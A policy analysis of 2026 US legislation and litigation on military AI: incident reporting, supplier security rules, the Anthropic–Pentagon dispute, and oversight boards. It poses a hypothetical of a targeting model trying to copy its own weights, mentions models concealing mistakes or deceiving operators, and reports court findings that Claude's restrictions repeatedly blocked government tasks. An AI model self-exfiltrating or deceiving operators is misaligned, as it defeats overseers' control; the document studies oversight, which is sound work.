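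The repository may nonetheless cover more systems than the reviews in the same section. The exceptions for non-lethal cyber capabilities and for systems that are not weapons do not mention the subsection on the repository. On a plain reading, the ministry could deploy its cyber model without a review but would still have to record the model's failures.

| | Section 1501 (House) | S. 4656, section 5 | Section 1634 (Senate committee) | Repository in Section 1647 (Senate committee) |
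|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | Harm, broken guardrails, degraded missions, near misses, vulnerabilities | Seven categories, including concerning behaviour | Acute national security risk; other matters through certification | Failures, unintended behaviour, near misses |
| **Who reports** | Not specified | Suppliers of designated frontier models | Large AI contractors and those that use a large developer's model | Not named in the founding clause |
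| **Deadline** | "Prompt" | 72 hours or 7 days | 72 hours, or up to 90 days | None in the founding clause |
| **First recipient** | An official the Secretary chooses | Under Secretary for Research and Engineering | Secretary of Defense | The repository |
| **Protection for the reporter** | Yes, against the department | None | None | None in the founding clause, but some operators have a separate channel |
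| **Congress** | Annual report, 2027 to 2031 | Notice within 7 days | Notice within 7 days of a contractor's report | Not mentioned in the founding clause |
| **Publication** | Not required; annual report is unclassified | Not required | Not required | Not mentioned in the founding clause |

### Protection for people who report

Section 1501 is the only one of these texts with a general protection for people who report. Members of the armed forces, civilian employees, contractors and subcontractors could report through a protected process. The department could not retaliate against someone who reports in good faith, or take adverse action over their job or contract, "on the basis of that report alone".

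The word "alone" weakens this protection considerably. If a company reported that its model had left an authorised network, the Pentagon could still cancel the contract because of what the model did. That may be reasonable, since a company shouldn't be able to keep a contract for a dangerous product just by reporting the problem. But a company deciding whether to report will expect the same financial loss whether the contract is cancelled for the report or for the model's behaviour, and it may hope that nobody notices the incident.

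The protection also restrains only the department. An engineer whose employer fires her for reporting would have to rely on other laws. One already forbids defence contractors from punishing employees who disclose a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, though different rules apply to work for intelligence agencies. A model's failed attempt to copy itself might not qualify as such a danger. California's more specific law protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

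Section 1647 of the Senate committee's bill has a narrower protection, which would let operators report doubts about a weapon's reliability or its controls "without fear of reprisal". Cyber capabilities are exempt from this requirement, but not from the repository requirement. S. 4656 and Section 1634 protect trade secrets and classified information in a report, but not the person who sends it. Both place the duty to report on companies, so neither would give employees a way to report on their own if their managers decided against it.

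Congress could remove most of this weakness by extending the House protection to cover retaliation by contractors and adding it to whichever reporting duty remains after the negotiations.

### Contractors' objections

Wiley's alert presents the contractors' case against Section 1501, which is that it is unclear who has to report, the definitions are "incredibly broad", and the protection may be weaker than companies would like. Wiley also suggests that companies may hesitate to show the government unfinished models if doing so exposes them to reporting, which could slow the department's adoption of AI.

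The complaint about who must report is correct. The Secretary has to require reports, but contractors appear only in the clause on protected disclosure, which describes what they "may" do. Congress or the Pentagon would have to decide whether contractors must report.

The breadth is partly deliberate. The subcommittee wanted the programme to follow established safety reporting systems, which collect near misses because these are more common than disasters and often have the same causes. In American aviation, pilots can report their own mistakes to NASA, which does not regulate them, and receive limited protection from penalties. But the Pentagon has 1.5 million users on GenAI.mil, and if one in a thousand reported a worrying answer each month, the designated official would receive 1,500 reports a month, most of them about ordinary errors. Sorting incidents by level would help, but somebody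 would have to read them first. S. 4656 would address this better by requiring the Pentagon to publish examples of reportable incidents for contractors within 90 days of enactment. The House could copy that clause but would need to adjust the timing, because new contracts would include the reporting duty after 30 days, up to two months before the guidance was due.

The warning about unfinished models is plausible for Section 1501, because a company could avoid the programme by keeping a model out of the Pentagon until it was finished. It is less plausible for S. 4656, which requires a covered company to report on all its models, whether or not it has shown them to the Pentagon. To avoid reporting, a company would have to give up its contract.

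The 72-hour deadline should be familiar to defence contractors, who already have 72 hours to report many cyber incidents on their own networks. Legal exposure is probably a greater concern. In its October letter, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked Congress to extend the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which protects companies from lawsuits over sharing information about cyber threats, from December 2026 to 2035. None of the AI reporting designs includes similar protection. The government would give up little by protecting companies from lawsuits over reports made on time and in good faith, as long as they could still face claims over the incident itself.

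### Civilian deadlines and the president's definition

California gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York allows 72 hours. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and a voluntary 2025 code of practice sets specific deadlines. Companies that signed the code have two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death, and 15 days for other serious harm. The code explicitly counts a model copying its own weights elsewhere as a cybersecurity breach.

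S. 4656 would require faster reporting than most civilian rules and cover many more events. This is reasonable because its reports are confidential and go to a customer that may be relying on the model at the time. The civilian rules give the public more information. California's emergency office also keeps individual reports confidential, but from 2027 it must produce an anonymized annual summary. The Pentagon's annual report under Section 1501 would be unclassified, with an optional classified annex, so Congress could ask the department to publish the main part with little change.

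All of these deadlines run from when someone discovers the incident or becomes aware of it, so a short deadline speeds up reporting but not discovery. Anthropic missed its January case in its first search and found it only months after the event. Even a 72-hour rule would therefore have produced a report around the same time as the voluntary disclosure.

NSPM-11's definition of AI incident response is narrower than any of these because it centres on degraded performance and lost data and largely leaves out how a model behaves. The Senate committee's bill would broaden the concept for AI agents. Section 1642 would require the Pentagon to issue binding security standards by 15 December 2027, including procedures for detecting, containing and recovering from "anomalous behavior, or unauthorized action by an agent". Units would then have instructions for handling a misbehaving agent even if its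 work was otherwise good. The standards would not by themselves require the Pentagon to report such incidents to anyone outside the department.

### A model tries to copy itself

Suppose the company that tuned the targeting model employs an engineer with a security clearance to maintain it. On day 0, she finds logs showing that the model tried to copy its weights to another server on the same classified network. Access controls blocked the attempt, nobody was hurt, and the model's recommendations were as accurate as usual.

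**Under S. 4656**, assuming the Secretary has designated the model, the attempt counts as a weight-security incident. The company must report it to the Under Secretary by day 3, because the stricter deadline applies instead of the seven days allowed for the behaviour category. It must describe what happened, which systems were affected, what it has done in response and whether it has told any other agency. The Secretary forwards the report to the six named offices at some point after that. If the report arrived on day 3, the Armed Services Committees should have a notice by day 10. The 60 analysts could still be using the model, because reporting the incident does not require anyone to suspend it.

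Under Section 1634, the company must first decide whether a failed attempt is an acute risk. If it decides so, the deadlines are still day 3 for the Secretary and day 10 for Congress. If it decides that the access controls worked and the danger has passed, it need not report the behaviour until the next certification, which could be as late as day 90, and the committees may not be told at all.

Under Section 1501, the engineer or her company could report through the protected process immediately, and the designated official would probably classify the attempt as a breach of guardrails or a near miss. If the official called for a department-wide response, the Pentagon would apparently have to stop using the model until someone had confirmed the fixes. If the official judged it a local problem with one server, work could continue. Congress would see the case only as part of the totals and trends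 in an annual report. The bill specifies the years of these reports but not the dates, so an incident just after one report might not reach Congress for almost two years.

Someone would record an unintended behaviour or a near miss in the repository, and an analyst might later connect it with similar attempts elsewhere. The founding clause sets no deadline for either step.

California's emergency office would probably not receive a report, because nobody was hurt and the model did not deceive its developer. Under NSPM-11, the attempt might not count as an incident.

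The public would not learn of the incident under any of these designs. None of them lists the intelligence committees as recipients, although the targeting model works with intelligence. If the CIA ran the same base model, it might not find out unless the Secretary chose to tell it. None of the texts requires anyone to inform the analysts whose recommendations came from the model. The company's own safety researchers might train the next version without knowing about the incident, because many of them have no security clearance and the logs are classified.

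## Security standards and contract terms for AI suppliers

In that example, access controls stopped the targeting model from copying itself. Whether a real supplier has such controls depends largely on its contract, because Congress regulates defence suppliers mostly through the Pentagon's purchasing. Congress orders the Pentagon to set a standard, and the Pentagon writes it into its procurement rules, the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS). Contracting officers then put the relevant clauses into contracts, and a supplier that breaches a clause can lose payment or the whole contract.

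### How a contract carries a safety duty

Congress has told the Pentagon to build its AI security rules on an existing programme, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). A company that handles sensitive but unclassified defence information must reach a set level of security before it can win a contract, according to the Pentagon's chief information officer. The programme also covers subcontractors. Contracting officers check a company's status in a database before they award work, according to the National Law Review, though a company that falls slightly short can have up to 180 days to fix the problems. A company that lies about its security can be sued under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its losses.

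Contracts have some advantages as a way to impose frontier safety requirements. The Pentagon can enforce them without a new regulator, and it can demand more from a company that hosts a targeting model than from one that sells a scheduling tool. But a contract binds only a company that wants the business, so it doesn't cover a cyber model that a defense ministry builds itself. The enforcer is also the customer, so if only a few companies can supply a frontier model, a department that ends a contract over poor security may hurt itself as much as the supplier.

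### What Sections 1512 and 1513 require

Section 1512 of the defence act for fiscal year 2026 deals with the department's own security policy. The text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) names seven threats that the policy must address:

- serialization attacks, which hide malicious code in the file that stores a model
- tampering with the model
- leaks of data
- prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the model will read
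- extraction, in which an attacker reconstructs a model by querying it many times
- jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards
- attacks through the supply chain

The policy must also set standards for testing, auditing and monitoring AI systems, but their stated purpose is to protect the systems from "corruption and unauthorized manipulation".

Section 1513 requires a security framework for AI suppliers, and then a change to the DFARS, or "other similar action", to make them follow it (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513*, 2025). It covers any company that develops, deploys, stores or hosts AI for the department under a contract, including one that only runs the servers and so might escape the reporting duty in S. 4656. The framework must deal with disloyal insiders, poisoned data, tampering, and theft or accidental exposure, and must protect the training data,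 source code and training methods as well as the weights.

The strictest requirements apply to the most capable systems, which skilled attackers would most want to steal. Suppliers must give these systems protection similar to that of a national security system. This changes little for the targeting model, because it already runs on a classified network. The office model is harder to protect because the company runs the same weights on commercial servers for the public, and a thief could take them from there. Protecting only the Pentagon's copy to this standard would therefore achieve very little. The section's definition of covered technology includes the company's own development systems, but only for AI that the department has acquired. It excludes an unreleased model, which a foreign intelligence service might want even more, until the department acquires it.

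Section 1513 requires the Secretary to weigh security against delay, considering American technological leadership as well as the department's own interests. The trade-offs should be transparent where feasible. The requirement is reasonable because a rule that drove away the best suppliers would leave the armed forces with worse models. But Congress did not ask to see the result of the comparison, and Hegseth had decided by January that moving too slowly was the greater danger. A careful comparison would also have to consider that delays are temporary, while stolen weights can't be recovered once a rival has copied them.

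### What has happened since the June deadline

The Section 1512 policy and a progress report to Congress on Section 1513 were both due on 16 June 2026, 180 days after the act became law. Neither appears to be public, although the Pentagon may have sent the progress report to the committees privately. A broader review of AI security under Section 1512 was due on 31 August, but there is no public sign that Congress has received it. *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*, an opinion piece published in the Washington Examiner that month, argued that the review could matter far beyond the Pentagon.

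The security framework has no deadline. It was still unfinished after the June date, according to *AI Framework for CMMC*, a guide for contractors by the consultancy Elevate. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* notes that CMMC began with a provision in the defence act for fiscal year 2020. The acquisition rule that put CMMC into contracts came in 2025, nearly six years after that act. At the same pace, AI suppliers would not face binding requirements until late 2031.

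The Pentagon weakened CMMC on 13 July by suspending its second phase, which would have required many companies to get certification from an outside assessor from 10 November. Companies will continue to assess themselves, Wakeman (2026) reported in *Pentagon halts Phase 2 of cybersecurity certification program, launches 60-day ‘reform’ review*. Officials feared that the cost would drive firms out of defence work. SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026) mentions an estimate of more than $7 billion for small businesses. The Department of War (2026) issued a memo that changed the acquisition rules to reflect the suspension but kept the underlying security standard in force. By late October, a task force had outlined short- and medium-term reforms, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

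If the Pentagon attaches AI rules to the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) in its present form, frontier developers will mostly assess their own security. Cost is a good argument against requiring outside assessment of a machine shop with 20 employees, but a weak one for a company with billions of dollars in revenue. The department could require outside assessment only for the few suppliers whose models fall under the strictest level.

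### The intelligence agencies

Section 6601, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601* (2025), requires the NSA director to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft or sabotage by foreign states. The director must identify weak points in AI development and supply chains, and ways to detect an attack and recover from it. The guidance could be very useful because the NSA knows how foreign hackers work, but no company has to follow it. Trump took the same voluntary approach in NSPM-11, telling officials to form partnerships with "willing" companies by 3 October. The White House suggested the government could share intelligence on threats, help vet staff and run joint exercises in attacking models.

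Section 6602 comes closer to addressing safety. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6602* (2025), the head of each intelligence agency must track and evaluate the performance of the AI it buys or builds, including its safety and trustworthiness. But Congress set no standard for a good result and did not require agencies to act on a bad one. Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions* calls the framework "threadbare" compared with Biden's guidance, which named specific risks that agencies had to reduce.

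The same section requires model contract terms, which agencies only have to consider. But these terms deal with data rights, competition and dependence on proprietary technology. Congress could have added a right to test the AI model and a duty to report changes in its behaviour. Another part of Section 6602 promotes sharing custom models, including their weights, between agencies. Sharing saves money and lets several teams find faults in the same model, but each copy is another place from which a spy could steal it.

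The Senate's intelligence bill would extend this work, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). Under Section 701, the NSA would run a three-year pilot to share threat intelligence with frontier developers. Section 704 would give outside researchers a place to study AI security and test models before deployment. The NSA would also have to examine whether the government's process for deciding which software flaws to disclose works for flaws in AI. That matters because an agency that finds a way to manipulate a rival's model might keep the method secret even if American models have the same weakness.

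Section 711 of the bill would ban models found to have generated child sexual abuse material or intimate images of adults without their consent. Agencies would have to remove such a model from their networks unless they could add safeguards or the supplier fixed the defect. None of the security clauses in the 2026 act links a model's behaviour to its removal in this way. Congress could treat models that deceive their operators or try to copy themselves the same way, though those faults would be harder to prove than the generation of an illegal image.

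### Security and safety

Most of these clauses are about security, which means keeping other people from stealing or altering a model, rather than safety, which means keeping the model itself from acting harmfully. A perfectly secure model can still be unsafe if its developer trained it badly.

The rules under Sections 1512 and 1513 could help prevent the deliberately caused misalignment that Apollo Research warns about, whether a foreign spy or a disloyal employee is responsible. Some controls, such as blocking the transfer of weights to unknown addresses, will also stop a model trying to copy itself as well as a thief. But the rules would not require anyone to test whether a model deceives its operators when nobody has tampered with it.

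| Clause | Theft and tampering | Harmful behaviour by the model | If a supplier falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1512 | Yes | Only partly, through testing and monitoring | No stated consequence |
| Section 1513 | Yes | Only where security controls also restrain the model | Contract remedies, once the rules exist |
| Section 6601 | Yes | A possible subject of voluntary collaboration | None, because it is guidance |
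| Section 6602 | Not directly | Agencies must track safety and trustworthiness | No stated consequence |
| Section 711 of the 2027 intelligence bill | No | Illegal or nonconsensual sexual images only | Removal, unless someone fixes the problem |

Strict security can hinder safety, as when a company's own researchers lack the clearance to read classified logs. A contract could require the supplier to keep a small team with clearance, and the agency to give that team prompt access after an incident.

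### Who can switch a model off

In NSPM-11, Trump demanded more control over suppliers than Congress did. Agencies must ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary is able to block, disable or degrade an AI system a mission depends on, or to change it materially without the government's knowledge and approval. It is unclear whether a supplier may shut a system down with the government's approval or must be unable to shut it down at all.

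There is a strong military case for a contract clause that removes a supplier's ability to disable its model remotely. A company should not be able to cut off analysts who are choosing targets during a battle just because its management has changed its mind or a new owner dislikes the war. Removing the remote channel also improves security, because a hacker who broke into the company could misuse it.

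Waiting for official approval could delay a supplier that has a good reason to intervene. If a company discovered that its model had begun to conceal its mistakes, it could withdraw the public version within an hour, but the version on the classified network would stay in use until an official approved a fix or a shutdown. Fixes for ordinary security flaws could be delayed too. Trump did not say who that official should be or how quickly they must answer. He also did not define "materially", so a supplier might reasonably treat a changed safety filter as minor, while an agency that relies on the old behaviour might not.

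The agency should still make the final decision, because a sudden shutdown could also kill people and the company may not know what the analysts are doing. But the agency should be required to decide. A contract could require the supplier to warn a named official immediately. Within a day, the official would have to suspend the model, accept the fix or give written reasons for continuing. The agency would also need a working fallback, because without one officials will be tempted to keep a faulty model running. S. 4656 would require a fallback for high-consequence uses.

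NSPM-11 requires the defence secretary, the Director of National Intelligence and other agency heads to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with the memorandum's policies. An agency can waive this requirement for up to a year. Its head must report the waiver to two White House advisers within 30 days, but the memorandum does not require anyone to tell Congress. Officials could in principle use this penalty to enforce safety, because the policies also require AI to be reliable and controllable, but the more obvious target is a supplier that tries to limit what the government does with its model.

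### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Trump signed NSPM-11 three months after such a conflict with Anthropic. The company had loosened its usual terms for national security customers but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and domestic mass surveillance. In January 2026, Hegseth ordered officials to make AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On 24 February he met Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave the company three days to accept the new terms. It refused on 26 February, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which takes these dates from the later court opinion.

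On 27 February, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to label the company a supply-chain risk. Mortlock, Mosman and Levine noted at the time, in *Anthropic Designated a “Supply Chain Risk”* (2026), that neither man had cited any legal authority. Hegseth made a formal determination on 3 March. Three days later, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

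The courts could reach opposite results because the Pentagon used two different laws. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) explained that each law has its own route for judicial review, so Anthropic had to sue in two places. Anthropic challenged the designation under a defence procurement statute in a federal district court in California, and the designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 directly in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

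The California court temporarily blocked the first designation on 26 March, and the government appealed a week later, according to a brief by Anthropic (2026). On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the second designation. It weighed the risk of financial harm to one company against judges managing how the Pentagon obtains "vital AI technology during an active military conflict", MeriTalk reported. In early June, the department reviewed and confirmed its decision.

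On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic. She found that its products were not a meaningful threat to national security and that the supply chain risk designation was "unlawful retaliation", according to *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026). *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that her order permanently blocked the measures she had reviewed but left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and buy from another supplier.

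The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite conclusion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), decided 2–1 on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had "ample support" for seeing a security risk. Restrictions built into Claude had stopped it from doing tasks for government users more than once. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract barred Claude's use in a military operation then under way. The majority found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because the company supported more regulation of AI. Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

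On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. On 20 November, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed several earlier rulings for the executive branch. No decision was public by early December. For now, the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude under the 2018 act remains in effect, while Lin's order blocks the other designation and the wider campaign against the company.

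### Limits set by suppliers or by Congress

The government's best argument is that a commander needs to know before an operation whether a tool will work, and that voters did not choose Anthropic to decide how the country fights. On this view, the law should set the limits on how the military uses AI, as it does under an "any lawful use" contract term.

Anthropic's lawyers answered that the Pentagon could have bought another model. The 2018 act allows exclusion only if "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available", and the lawyers argued that declining to buy seems less intrusive than a formal label the government normally applies to companies from hostile countries (Bloomberg, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, 2026). In its October petition, the company warned that the ruling would give the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors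 without any evidence of bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026).

Both sides have a point, but suppliers are still not a dependable source of limits. Anthropic could keep Claude out of autonomous weapons, but it could not bind its competitors. By May, the Pentagon had announced agreements with eight AI companies for its classified networks. A supplier can also relax its terms under commercial pressure, and outsiders may never learn what the terms are. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) covers the department's contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, but The Intercept had to sue to get the records. A statute is public, applies to every supplier and can cover models that the government builds itself.

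The government's appeal to the law is convincing only if the law contains suitable limits. The main rules on autonomous weapons are in Directive 3000.09, which the defence secretary can rewrite. Unless Congress legislates, a contract that permits any lawful use leaves many important choices to the customer. Supplier limits were a poor substitute for legislation, but in this case they were stricter than anything Congress had enacted.

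Elected officials should decide what a model may be used for, but the developer often knows more about when it is likely to fail. The D.C. Circuit's reasoning could discourage developers from acting on that knowledge, because the majority counted restrictions trained into Claude as part of the risk. The judges relied on refusals and a dispute that had actually occurred, and did not hold that every safeguard makes a supplier dangerous. Even so, a cautious company might now hesitate to train a model to refuse some requests, or to send the Pentagon an incident report that officials could use as evidence against the company.

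Congress could address this by amending the 2018 act so that a safety restriction disclosed before purchase, or a warning given in good faith, does not by itself count as a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon could still reject the product, which even Lin's order allows, but it could no longer use such a disclosure or warning alone as grounds for excluding the supplier from other contractors' defence work.

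## Independent review by people with security clearances

If a supplier warned the Pentagon about its own model, the warning would go to a department that wants to use the model. Inspectors general and congressional committees can look into classified programmes, but few of them have staff who could test a frontier model. Several authors have therefore proposed review by people or bodies outside the operating agency who have the security clearance needed to inspect classified systems. The main 2026 bills on military AI would not create any such reviewers. The Senate's intelligence bill comes closest, but it would let outside researchers test models only before deployment and would give them no right to inspect systems in use.

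### What the proposals ask for

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, described the problem as one black box inside another in her 2025 book *The Double Black Box*. The outer box is the secrecy that keeps outsiders from seeing what a security agency does. The inner box is the AI model, because even its builders often cannot explain how it reached a result. In an earlier Just Security essay of the same title, Deeks wrote that Congress is short of staff and expertise and that courts largely defer to the executive on security.

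Ashley Deeks proposes several checks because she thinks no single one will be enough. In a podcast interview, Rozenshtein, Deeks and Patja's *The Double Black Box* (2025), she suggested a law modelled on the rules for covert action. It would require the president to approve very high-risk uses of AI personally, after hearing from the security agencies and their lawyers, and then notify Congress. She also sees close allies as a check, since their forces work alongside American ones and may want to know how an American system behaves. According to Patel's *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI* (2025), Deeks's book also proposes an expert oversight board, potentially modelled on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), which reviews counterterrorism programmes.

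Faiza Patel, who co-directs the national security programme at the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal think tank, considers a board of this kind critical. She is less sure about notices to Congress, because the covert-action model assumes a small number of separate decisions, whereas an AI system that supports commanders may run all day. This is a good reason to prefer a standing reviewer, who can look at months of a system's work instead of waiting for a notice.

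Patel and Patrick Toomey, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, had already set out a detailed design in Just Security's *An Oversight Model for AI in National Security*. Congress could expand PCLOB or create a new body. Either way, they ask for:

- authority over all AI in national security systems, from the first decision to deploy it through later changes
- access to training data, testing processes and models, as well as to classified documents and staff
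- a senior official in each agency who must tell the reviewers about every existing or proposed system
- power to recommend that an agency stop using a system if the need for it does not meaningfully outweigh the risks
- full-time members, more technical staff on better pay, and a committee of outside experts
- a duty to seek declassification of the body's reports

Patel and Toomey focus on risks to privacy, civil rights and civil liberties. A model that hid its mistakes from the analysts choosing targets abroad might not violate any American's rights, so it could fall outside the review body's mandate. Congress could use most of their design for frontier safety, but it would have to add severe risks and loss of control to that mandate.

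The Toda Peace Institute's *When the Guardrails Come Off* makes a narrower proposal, calling for independent technical bodies with security clearances to verify that the safeguards in AI contracts work in classified deployments. Such a body could have checked whether the Pentagon was respecting Anthropic's limits, but it would have much less to verify under a contract that allows any lawful use.

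Forethought, a research organisation, is mainly worried that a leader could use military AI to seize power. Even a perfectly aligned model would not prevent this if it were loyal to the person staging the coup. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* proposes keeping comprehensive logs of government AI use as federal records, and using software to automatically flag suspicious behaviour to an oversight body. It also recommends letting security whistleblowers talk freely to Congress and giving the Government Accountability Office more capacity to audit AI in national security. If the government ever runs its own frontier project, Forethought wants mandatory external audits and oversight that can work under classification rules.

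The remaining approach is to give clearances to evaluators outside the government. *Defense GenAI Placemat* (2023), from the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a think tank, recommended defence models that cleared researchers could inspect and instrument. A more recent proposal would use federally funded research centres, which are private non-profits that work for the government under long-term agreements. FAS's *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) names MITRE, the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute as candidates. They have experience in AI and cybersecurity, and their agreements restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the developers they would assess. Federal officials would still make the final decision. But the Pentagon sponsors several of these centres,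 so they would not be independent of the customer.

### The board that inspects nuclear weapons plants

Congress has dealt with a similar problem before. From the Second World War until the 1980s, American officials shielded nuclear weapons plants from independent oversight to maximise production, and workers, nearby communities and the environment suffered serious harm, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Erosion of Independent Health and Safety Oversight* (2026). In September 1988 Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) through the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 1989, according to Sosson's Energy Department presentation, *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2026). The Energy Secretary still both operated and regulated the plants, much as the defence secretary does with military AI.

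The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board is meant to have five members, all civilians and experts in nuclear safety. The president appoints them with the Senate's consent, and no more than three may belong to one party, according to the board's website. Its staff analyse designs and procedures, and resident inspectors watch hazardous work at five sites. Employees, contractors and members of the public can report safety concerns to the board.

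The board can issue formal recommendations to the Energy Department but cannot give it orders. The Secretary must answer each recommendation in public but does not have to follow it, as Exchange Monitor's *Weapons Complex Monitor Vol. 36 No. 38* explains. The recommendations have still been effective. One in 1995 led the department to adopt a common safety system, under which contractors analyse the hazards of a job before they start it. AllGov's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*, an undated profile, reports that the department had never formally rejected a recommendation.

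Accepted recommendations are not always carried out quickly, though. In 2021 the Secretary accepted a recommendation on nuclear safety requirements, and Sosson still listed it among the department's continuing priorities in April 2026. In June 2026 a fire broke out in a glove box, a sealed cabinet for handling plutonium, at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Horwath (2026) reported in *Federal safety board raises concerns about glove box fire at Los Alamos* that the board told Congress this was the fourth preventable fire of its kind since 2023. Most glove boxes in the building lacked the automatic fire suppression that the rules require. Without the board, the public might not have known that the fires were part of a pattern, but the board's warnings had not prevented the fourth fire.

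### How the Energy Department restricted access

In May 2018 the department issued Order 140.1, which let officials withhold documents they considered unfinished and put lower-hazard facilities outside the board's reach. Congress responded in the defence act for fiscal year 2020, which requires the Secretary to give the board "prompt and unfettered access" to the facilities, staff and information that the board considers necessary. Every six months, the board must tell Congress about any written request for information that the Secretary has denied. In February 2022 the department and the board signed a memorandum of understanding on how they would work together.

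The six-monthly reports show when the arrangement broke down. In July 2025, the acting chairman reported no denials (Summers, 2025). In January 2026, his successor reported delays but still no formal denials (Lee, 2026). On 29 January, the National Nuclear Security Administration, which runs the Energy Department's weapons programme, stopped sending the board regular reports from its Nevada office without telling the board's staff, who had received them for years (DNFSB, 2026).

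On 10 March, two senior officials sent field offices new instructions on dealing with the board. Staff at the Nevada site noticed a trend of denials after the instructions, according to DNFSB's *Nevada National Security Site (NNSS) Cognizant Engineer Report for April 2026* (2026). In an April letter, Lee (2026) asked the Secretary to grant the outstanding requests or formally deny them himself. By July the department had explicitly denied eight requests in six months. The denials prevented the board from reviewing, among other things, electrical testers that protect nuclear explosives from stray current at the Pantex plant, Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026) reported.

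The Department of Energy argues that the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board has no jurisdiction over what it asked for, according to nuclear-news' *DOE Again Denies Access to Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2026), which rejects the argument. The Los Alamos Study Group, a disarmament organisation, reported that board staff considered the denials worse than those of 2018. The board still lacked full access in late November, when *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026) listed unredacted reports, schedules of highly hazardous work and operational databases among the material the board could not see.

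By then the board had almost no members. Its chair, Joyce Connery, retired in January 2025, leaving two of the three members legally required for a quorum, according to the DNFSB Office of the Inspector General (2025). Thomas Summers left when his term ended on 18 October. Nuclear News' *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum* (2025) reported that Patricia Lee has been the only member since then and that her term ends in October 2027. The 2020 act that protected the board's access also made this kind of decline more likely by stopping most members from staying on after their terms, a restriction that GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025) highlights.

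Before he left, Summers delegated some powers to senior staff, including the power to demand reports from the department, according to Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 29 No. 40*. The inspectors therefore kept working. But after a year without a quorum, the board can offer only nonbinding advice, The Spokesman-Review reported, citing GAO. The department never had to obey the board's recommendations, so the power the board has lost is to make the Secretary answer them in public.

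The department has meanwhile been changing the rules that the board checks against. In July the board complained that it could not see large numbers of draft directives. On 13 August the department announced Project Velocity, which revised 46 operating directives and cancelled four. The department describes this as a move from checking procedures to judging performance. In a letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), senators raised concerns that the project weakens safety protections and ends standardised reporting of accidents and injuries, and asked the department's inspector general to investigate.

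### The privacy board

PCLOB is the closer precedent for AI because it reviews secret programmes rather than physical plants. It began as an advisory body in the White House after the 9/11 Commission recommended it, and Congress made it an independent agency in 2007, according to PolicyRisk's *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*. Its best-known report, in 2014, examined the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records. The board's majority concluded that the programme lacked a valid legal basis and should end, and Congress ended it the following year. Edward Snowden had already revealed the programme, but the board's members used classified evidence to check the government's claims about how useful it was.

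In 2023 the board had 25 employees, only one of them identified as a technologist, and a budget of $12.3 million, according to Patel and Toomey. They compare that budget with the roughly $175 billion spent on counterterrorism in 2018, which works out to seven cents of oversight for every $1,000. The chair is the board's only full-time member, and when Patel and Toomey wrote, only one member had ever served a full six-year term. The board had by then published eight reports on counterterrorism programmes and four follow-up assessments. Patel and Toomey found no complaints about access in the board's reports. Critics, including one of the board's members, faulted it for not seeking to declassify a report on XKeyscore, an NSA tool for searching intercepted data.

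In January 2025 Trump dismissed the board's three Democratic members, which left one Republican and no quorum. The board could no longer start investigations or issue formal reports in its own name. It continued some work, including a recent report on facial recognition at airports that Patel mentioned in July. Two of the dismissed members sued. A district judge ruled for them in May 2025, but the federal appeals court in Washington suspended the ruling.

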